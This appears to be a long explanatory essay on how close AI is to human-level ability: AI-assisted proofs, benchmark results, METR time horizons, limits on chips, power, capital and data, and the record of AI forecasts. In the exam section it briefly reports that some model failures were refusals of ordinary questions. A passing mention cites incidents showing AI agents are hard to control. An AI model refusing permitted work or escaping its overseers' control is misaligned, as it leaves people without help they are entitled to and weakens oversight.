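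On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude start with an easier setting and then move to another where he thought two ideas might combine. Alpöge therefore chose much of the direction, though by his account Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as the mathematician Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

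Alpöge did not publish a version of the proof that people can read. His attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Reading the code at one line every ten seconds would take about 24 working years, so it is hard to tell how much the proof owes to new ideas and how much to an enormous quantity of correct work. In Vinge's terms, a merely faster mind could do that much work, but only a mind that was better in kind could have ideas that no person would ever have had.

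An earlier result, AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, is easier to judge. That hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and limits the error less tightly. Human experts have worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

On 18 October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later. Mathematicians had posed the conjecture in 1991 and knew that a proof would settle several other problems, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. People had proved Kakeya in three dimensions as recently as 2025, and the new result covers every dimension. OpenAI described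 the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This statement, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture, dates from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine products of the grid's entries, but the determinant subtracts half of them, which allows a shortcut. A 30 by 30 grid has about 2.7 × 10³² products, yet the shortcut finds the determinant in about 18,000 steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

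Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof is the beginning of superintelligence. The proof is much better evidence for that than a chess program's victory, since the same kind of model also writes software, holds conversations and does accounts. But with both the proof and chess, people had already stated the problem exactly and a computer could check the answer, and most intellectual work has neither advantage.

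### Paid work

Freelance projects are a more direct test of the definition. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. People judged the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

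A score of 41.3 per cent is closer to human level than it sounds, because a second freelancer of equal skill would produce worse work than the first on nearly half the projects, and so would also score well below 100 per cent. The score is still too low for a client to leave the work to the agent. Each project also comes with a clear brief and ends with a file to hand over, while many jobs require people to work out what needs doing and to remember what happened last year.

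### Easy questions and reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reliably answer questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four. Each group contains an original and three close variants, which might use different names or a rearranged picture. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong and at least three of four people had got it right.

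They put every question to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent on the stricter measure. The table shows results for some of the models.

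| Model | One try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

Some of the failures are refusals rather than mistakes. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4 per cent on the stricter measure.

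The exam does not show that people are more reliable than the best models overall, because people made mistakes too. On the originals that stayed in the exam, a single person was right 90.8 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. The best models therefore did better than a typical person on one try. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time.

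It does show that models and people struggle with different tasks. The models did best on mathematics and worst on vision, while people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. About half of their shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions they got wrong on all six tries.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to help with vision. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on vision questions, compared with a rise from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

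In another 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one it was asked. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the key condition. People can make the same mistake, but it is worrying in a system that they want to use on new problems.

### Robots

General-purpose language models can now control robots, though not well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised models do much better on narrow jobs. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success.

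The clumsiness of robots is weak evidence against human-level AI, because the definition covers intellectual work. A mathematician who cannot move her hands is no less intelligent. Clumsy robots could still delay any research that depends on handling equipment.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR, which estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, has also tried to test models' judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

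*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that METR has only a few tasks of this sort, so nobody can yet measure a reliable trend.

AI ability can be uneven even within one company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which the company's agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

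### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its time horizon is the human completion time at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model takes.

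The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubled about every 3.6 months, and found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

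Individual measurements can mislead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of five hours. In March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January forecast, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since the Opus 4.6 estimate.

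### What the trend implies for 2030

The end of 2029 is 37 months away, which leaves time for about ten more doublings at METR's rate:

27 × 2^(37/3.6) ≈ 34,000 hours

At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 17 working years. Another year of growth would raise that tenfold, to about 170 working years by the end of 2030. A model with the 2029 horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a software project that would take 17 engineers a year. If the same were true of other intellectual work, it would be hard to deny that Vinge had been right.

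The projection has several weak points, starting with the 50 per cent threshold. A company that runs a model five times on a task it completes half the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent, but unless the company can check the results, it cannot tell which are good. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent means it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of 23 minutes. Under the same assumption, a model with a horizon of 17 working years could do about three months' work with 99 per cent reliability.

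The restriction to checkable tasks is at least as important. A person writing 500 lines of Lean an hour would take 17 working years to write out the Riemann proof, so Claude, with Alpöge's guidance, has already completed a task about as long as those projected for the end of 2029. Length seems to be a small obstacle when a computer can check every step. We can infer much less from the projection about long tasks whose result remains in doubt until the end, such as founding a company or developing a scientific theory.

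METR also has few very long tasks to test models on. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR 2026). In the new set, METR mostly had to estimate how long people would need. Nobody will ever time a large sample of people on 17-year projects, so METR cannot measure the tasks at the far end of the projection in the same way.

Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on METR's trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of growth at the present rate. He could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

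Growth in time horizons may also be less regular than the simple trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Progress from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress beyond 27 hours could include another easy stretch or a very hard one.

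Even the recent rate is uncertain. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6, although the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. At that rate, the projection for the end of 2029 is six working years instead of 17.

### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal tasks. At 80 per cent success, he puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, as Faisal reports. Estimates from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

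The size of the gap depends a good deal on the success rate chosen. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. Their horizon at 50 per cent success should therefore be near three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is much larger at 80 per cent, possibly because some of the tasks employees assign are impossible or badly described. If a quarter of the tasks were like that, no model could complete 80 per cent of them. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms of his argument.

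OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also acknowledges that the company's agents perform unevenly. According to Newsroom America, the paper found that they do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. So the gap is real, though its size is disputed. The table shows how much the starting point and growth rate affect the projection. A doubling every seven months is roughly the rate from 2019 through 2025, which Cotra describes as a little less than two doublings a year.

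| Horizon in late 2026 | Doubling time | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR, 50% success) | 3.6 months | 17 working years | 170 working years |
| 27 hours (METR, 50% success) | 7 months | 6 working months | 21 working months |
| 16 minutes (Naam, 80% success) | 3.6 months | 2 working months | 20 working months |
| 16 minutes (Naam, 80% success) | 7 months | 10 hours | 34 hours |

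Naam's starting point is about a hundred times lower than METR's, but with a doubling every 3.6 months this causes a delay of only two years. If growth is also slower, the effect is much larger, and AI would end 2030 able to do less than a week's work on its own. The rate of growth on real work is therefore the most important number in this dispute, and one of the least certain, since Naam's estimate for OpenAI covers only four months.

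### Whether the weaknesses are disappearing

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses the "jagged frontier". Some people think AI is improving quickly on every part of it, so the weak areas will reach human level a little later than the strong ones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, relies heavily on the time-horizon trend and has called METR's test the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). According to Naam, the project's leaders still expect a singularity fairly soon. OpenAI is also planning for rapid progress. In September its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by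 March 2028.

The freelance projects are some of the best evidence for this view. In 13 months the score rose from 2.5 per cent, or one success for every 39 failures, to 41.3 per cent, or about one for every 1.4. That is a 27-fold improvement in the odds of success. If the odds improved as much again in the next 13 months, the score would reach about 95 per cent by the end of 2027. Two measurements are too few for a reliable trend, and the last projects may be much harder than the first. But anyone who regards failure at ordinary paid work as a lasting weakness has to explain this rapid improvement.

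Naam and others think that the remaining weaknesses are different problems, which success in mathematics and programming will not solve. They base this on how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works very well when a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program that passes its tests, but badly when success is a matter of opinion or takes years to become clear, as with a choice of research direction. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

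Naam adds that benchmarks share the bias of the training, because their makers prefer tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Perception looks like the least durable of these weaknesses. Newer models did better on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, though longer reasoning barely helped. The share of groups with all 16 answers right rose from 74 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 90 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62 per cent for Fable 5.2. Developers can also produce any number of pictures whose contents they know, so they can reward correct answers in training.

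Reliability on short tasks is improving at a similar pace, since the same models made large gains across the whole exam. But Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that models will soon be able to stay reliable through months of work.

The case for a lasting weakness is strongest for open-ended judgment. METR's staff saw improvement within a year, but they scored only a few tasks and did not want to use any of the results. The mathematical successes do not settle whether the weakness will last either, because a person steered the search in the only collaboration described in detail. Judgment is also the ability an AI would most need to improve itself without people. An AI that miscounts coffee mugs could still do excellent research on algorithms.

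Uneven ability also affects how long it would take to get from human-level to superhuman AI. A machine reaches human level only when its weakest important ability does, and by then its mathematics and programming would be far beyond anyone's. It would therefore already be superhuman at a great deal of intellectual work. To be superhuman at nearly all of it, the machine would still have to improve its weakest abilities from the level of a capable person to that of the best, and those abilities would have been the slowest to improve.

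## What could slow AI progress before 2030

Projections to 2030 assume that AI will keep improving at its recent rate. Developers have sustained that rate by using far more chips, electricity, money and text each year. Many people expect progress to slow because these inputs cannot keep growing so fast for long. Governments or companies might also slow progress deliberately.

### The argument from inputs

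The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI has improved quickly because developers train each generation of models with far more computation than the last.
2. To continue, they need rapid growth in chips, power, capital and data.
3. At least one of these cannot keep growing at the same rate beyond about 2030.
4. Progress will therefore slow.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Four more years at those rates would multiply the compute by 625 and the cost by 150, raising the cost of a $500 million training run to $75 billion.

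In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Its paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four limits on that growth: power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a very large network of chips). Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. Even so, the paper concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, would probably be possible by 2030. This estimate concerns technical feasibility and does not predict whether anyone would pay for such a run.

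Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a later study, *AI in 2030*. It expected growth in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy to continue to 2030, and thought the most credible causes of a slowdown were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

Another of its analyses, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is more pessimistic. A company that needs a little computing power can rent it immediately. One that needs much more has to build data centres, then power plants, and eventually has to pay for new chip factories. The analysis estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, so longer waits slow spending. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth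 of computing around 2030, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

The argument's first premise is weaker than it was in 2024. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, training a leading model in late 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a thirtieth of that. OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less compute in its main training than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Yet AI improved faster in 2026. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the largest models may still be on the trend. Developers also need computing power for experiments and for serving customers, so a shortage could slow them even if their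 training runs stayed small.

### Chips

An AI chip needs very fast memory, which a factory joins to the processor in a delicate step called advanced packaging. In 2024 Epoch AI expected memory and packaging to limit chip supply more than the manufacture of the processors themselves. Memory is now scarce, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027, according to its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

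Manufacturers cannot add factory capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and that building a new advanced one takes four or five. A factory that a company started planning in early 2027 would open in 2031 or 2032. Factories that already exist or are under construction will therefore make nearly all the chips available to developers by 2030.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than training compute. The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an example it gave, their computing power grows fourfold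 a year and the world's grows threefold.

One can use the same figures to find out how long fourfold growth can last. Suppose the two companies started 2026 with a 20 per cent share, and that the compute they can spend on training grows in step with their total. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year. They cannot use more than all the chips in the world, so the growth must end after t years, where:

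0.2 × (4/3)^t = 1

t = ln 5 / ln (4/3) ≈ 5.6 years

That is the summer of 2031. If the world's computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate for new chips, the answer is 3.4 years.

| Growth in the world's AI computing power | The two companies use half of it | They use all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | Early 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| 2.5-fold a year | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Google, Meta and Chinese developers will not give up their chips, so half is a more realistic limit than all. Anthropic and OpenAI may also reach that limit sooner than the table implies. According to data in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys more computing power every year.

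When they reach the limit, their computing power will grow only as fast as the world's. If their growth slows from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year at the end of 2027, they would have about a quarter as much computing power at the end of 2030 as they would have had without the slowdown. If it slows in mid-2029, they would have about half as much.

Developers have also increased training compute by training models for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

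### Electric power

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 a year by 2030, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts, and one gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI expects the largest single training run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, or about 4 to 14 per cent of that average.

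Companies have announced more than enough projects, but they will not build all of them. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, the planned data centres would need more electricity than current peak demand, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

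The difficulty in powering data centres is mostly timing. A developer can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years but may wait longer for a grid connection. Some American developers plan to burn natural gas on site instead. The IEA calculates that they would need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because its demand swings sharply and the supply must not fail. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders jumped by 70 per cent in 2025.

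AI data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the IEA expects their use to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of only about 25 per cent a year. OpenAI got about a third more computing from each unit of power in 2025 than in 2024. If the whole industry kept improving at that rate and the IEA's forecast held, AI computing power would grow only about 1.67-fold a year (1.25 × 1.33), far below the 2.5-fold growth in new chips.

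This calculation probably exaggerates the slowdown. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while electricity use rose by half, so either the chips became more efficient than OpenAI's figures suggest or many were not yet running. But if the IEA is even roughly right, power will limit growth before 2030.

### Capital

Five technology companies' capital investment exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to over $700 billion. The IEA also says that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own resources. The builders therefore depend on lenders, who can decide to stop lending in much less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

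The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. If the company's customers disappear, the chipmaker loses both its sales to the company and its investment. The Bank warned that trouble in one part of the system was becoming more likely to spread to others. Investors had repeatedly changed their expectations of AI earnings since July.

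The usual reply is that AI companies will earn enough to cover this spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *AI in 2030* argued that if AI revenue roughly tripled each year, it could justify the spending needed to continue the trend.

However, if Anthropic's $30 billion revenue tripled every year, it would reach $2.4 trillion by the spring of 2030, around three times the revenue of the largest companies today. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the chips, fourfold growth would also require AI investment to more than double every year. Even if investment only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic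 growth dramatically. AI would then already be doing a large share of human work, so the reply partly relies on the success it is meant to explain.

The IEA expects much less, forecasting about $4 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025. That averages $800 billion a year over five years, equivalent to steady growth of about 12 per cent a year. On this forecast, the present boom would soon level off.

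A crash in AI investment would slow progress less than one might expect, because the data centres already built would still exist. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, projected that models would have 200 to 400 times as much compute by 2031 as those deployed when it was written, and that a burst bubble might reduce this at most threefold. If compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold reduction amounts to a delay of about eight months. The estimate seems optimistic for a severe crash, in which companies might cancel unfinished data centres and lay off researchers.

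### Training data

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text grows more slowly than training compute, which grows about fivefold each year. A common rule is to increase the size of the model and its training data by the same factor, so the amount of text needed rises with the square root of the compute. Fivefold growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year.

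Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI has estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text exist. If training datasets grow 2.2-fold a year from 2025, developers would reach that limit around the end of 2027. Models can learn from the same text about four times before repetition becomes much less useful, which would move the date to 2029. The forum comment is more pessimistic. It describes a shortage as plausible with the computers of 2026 and a severe one as probable with those of 2028 to 2030.

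Developers can work around a shortage of text by training models on images, video and sound, or on new text written by models, known as synthetic data. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs no human example of the answer. But both synthetic data and reinforcement learning work best where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, a model that trains on its own output may learn its own mistakes. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress most in open-ended judgment, where AI is already weakest. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, because the model has to attempt each task many times, so using it to ease the data shortage increases the demand for chips.

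### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

The strongest reason to doubt a serious slowdown is that algorithms keep improving. If OpenAI and Anthropic had only a quarter of the computing power expected at the end of 2030, better algorithms would make up the loss in about nine months at the sixfold annual rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated. With half, it would take less than five months.

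The weakness of this reply is that a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. *My picture of the present in AI* points out that researchers need computing power for experiments. Companies would also have to choose between research and serving the paying customers whose money they need to buy more chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

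A modest shortage would still probably delay superhuman AI by only months. That could push its arrival past the end of 2030 if it would otherwise have come that year, but it would make little difference to someone who expects it in 2028 or 2045.

### Laws, pauses and accidents

People could also deliberately slow AI, even with plenty of chips and money, but current laws do little to slow it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these laws limits how capable a model can be or how much computation can be used to train it.

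At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on building superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. MIRI wants governments to agree on an international halt to frontier AI development that leads towards superintelligence.

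A serious accident might persuade governments to do what these appeals have not. The Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups, and it now treats this as a growing threat to the financial system. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactor construction until 2012, although rising costs had already reduced orders. But France opened dozens of reactors in the 1980s.

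France's reactors illustrate Vinge's argument that banning a technology only lets someone else get it first. He thought this would be true of AI even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it.

Events in 2026 mostly support him. In November Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, yet within two weeks it had announced the Riemann proof and released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day as OpenAI did. The US government's strongest restrictions on AI limit the chips that China can buy, and they are meant to slow China rather than the United States.

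Training a leading model takes a huge data centre and chips that only a few companies can make, so the work is more conspicuous than Vinge foresaw. The IEA already tracks AI data centres by satellite. If the United States and China agreed on a ban, they could probably detect most violations, at least for a few years. Vinge's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that they would agree to a ban than to doubt that a ban would work.

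Better algorithms would gradually weaken a ban on large training runs. If governments limited runs to 10²⁶ operations and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, after four years a legal run would achieve as much as one of about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations today. The limit would also slow research into algorithms, but governments would probably still have to keep lowering it.

Opposition to data centres may delay AI progress before 2030 more than fear of superintelligence will. The IEA reports that communities are resisting new sites because of electricity prices and environmental damage. Local opponents can hold up a project even if they have no opinion on superintelligence.

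### Whether the chances are concentrated before 2030

If growth slows sharply after about 2030, the years before it may offer the best chance of superhuman AI for a long time. Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute superhuman AI needs, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that suffices. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute and sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms together multiply effective compute by 30 a year, or about one and a half tenfold increases. If the combined growth then fell to threefold, each year would bring only about half of a tenfold increase. Superhuman AI would be about three times as likely to arrive in a year before the slowdown as in a year after it, and if it had not arrived by 2031, the expected wait would be long.

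A slowdown in 2031 cannot make arrival by 2030 more likely. Someone who gives a 25 per cent chance of arrival by the end of 2030 should still give 25 per cent after learning that growth will slow the following year. They should instead think arrival in the rest of the 2030s less likely, and arrival in later decades, or never, more likely. If the slowdown begins in 2028, it also lowers the chance of arrival by 2030.

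The growth rates may also change more gradually. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep training new models. The IEA thinks data centres could grow faster after 2030 than it forecasts, as investment relieves the shortages of chips and energy equipment. Chip factories that companies start planning now would open around then. Growth might therefore dip in the late 2020s and recover in the early 2030s, which would make the years just before 2030 less favourable than the reasoning assumes.

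The argument also depends on computation being what superhuman AI lacks. If it instead requires a new idea, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience, its chance of arriving in any given year depends more on how many capable researchers are looking for that idea than on computation. Even if companies can no longer afford to make each model much larger than the last, they could have more such researchers in the 2030s than they do now, particularly if AI can do the research.

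## What past and present forecasts are worth

Nobody can calculate from the supply of chips and electricity when a missing idea will be found, so every predicted date for superhuman AI depends partly on judgment. People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was wrong. This record may also count against predictions of 2030.

### The record up to 2012

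Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI:

- If someone gave a range of years, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
- If a prediction combined the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
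- If someone dated only a weaker machine or a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it.

These rules make the predictions comparable, but they discard a lot of information. They would reduce Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 to the single year 2017, so his forecast would count as a failure from 2018 even though it is still open.

The dates experts predicted were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise with 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs, and found no visible difference. They also tested the complaint that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the others (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Vinge's prediction also fits, since 2017 was 24 years away when he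 wrote.

Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence, and two-thirds of the expert predictions did fall outside the window. The comparison shows that experts and amateurs made similar guesses, which suggests that the experts used little knowledge that the amateurs lacked. It can't show whether the experts were more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

People learn to predict well when they make many similar predictions and soon find out which were right, but someone who predicts the first human-level AI may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can estimate how long hard work will take, but not how long they will wait for an insight. They asked, for example, how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, which few forecasters had expected.

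### Kelly's list

Wishful thinking might also explain bad forecast dates. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She found that the years in which they expected this to become possible matched the years in which they would turn seventy, but she did not keep her data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, collected predictions of the Singularity and the forecasters' birth dates, and published the results in The Technium as *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He named the idea after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

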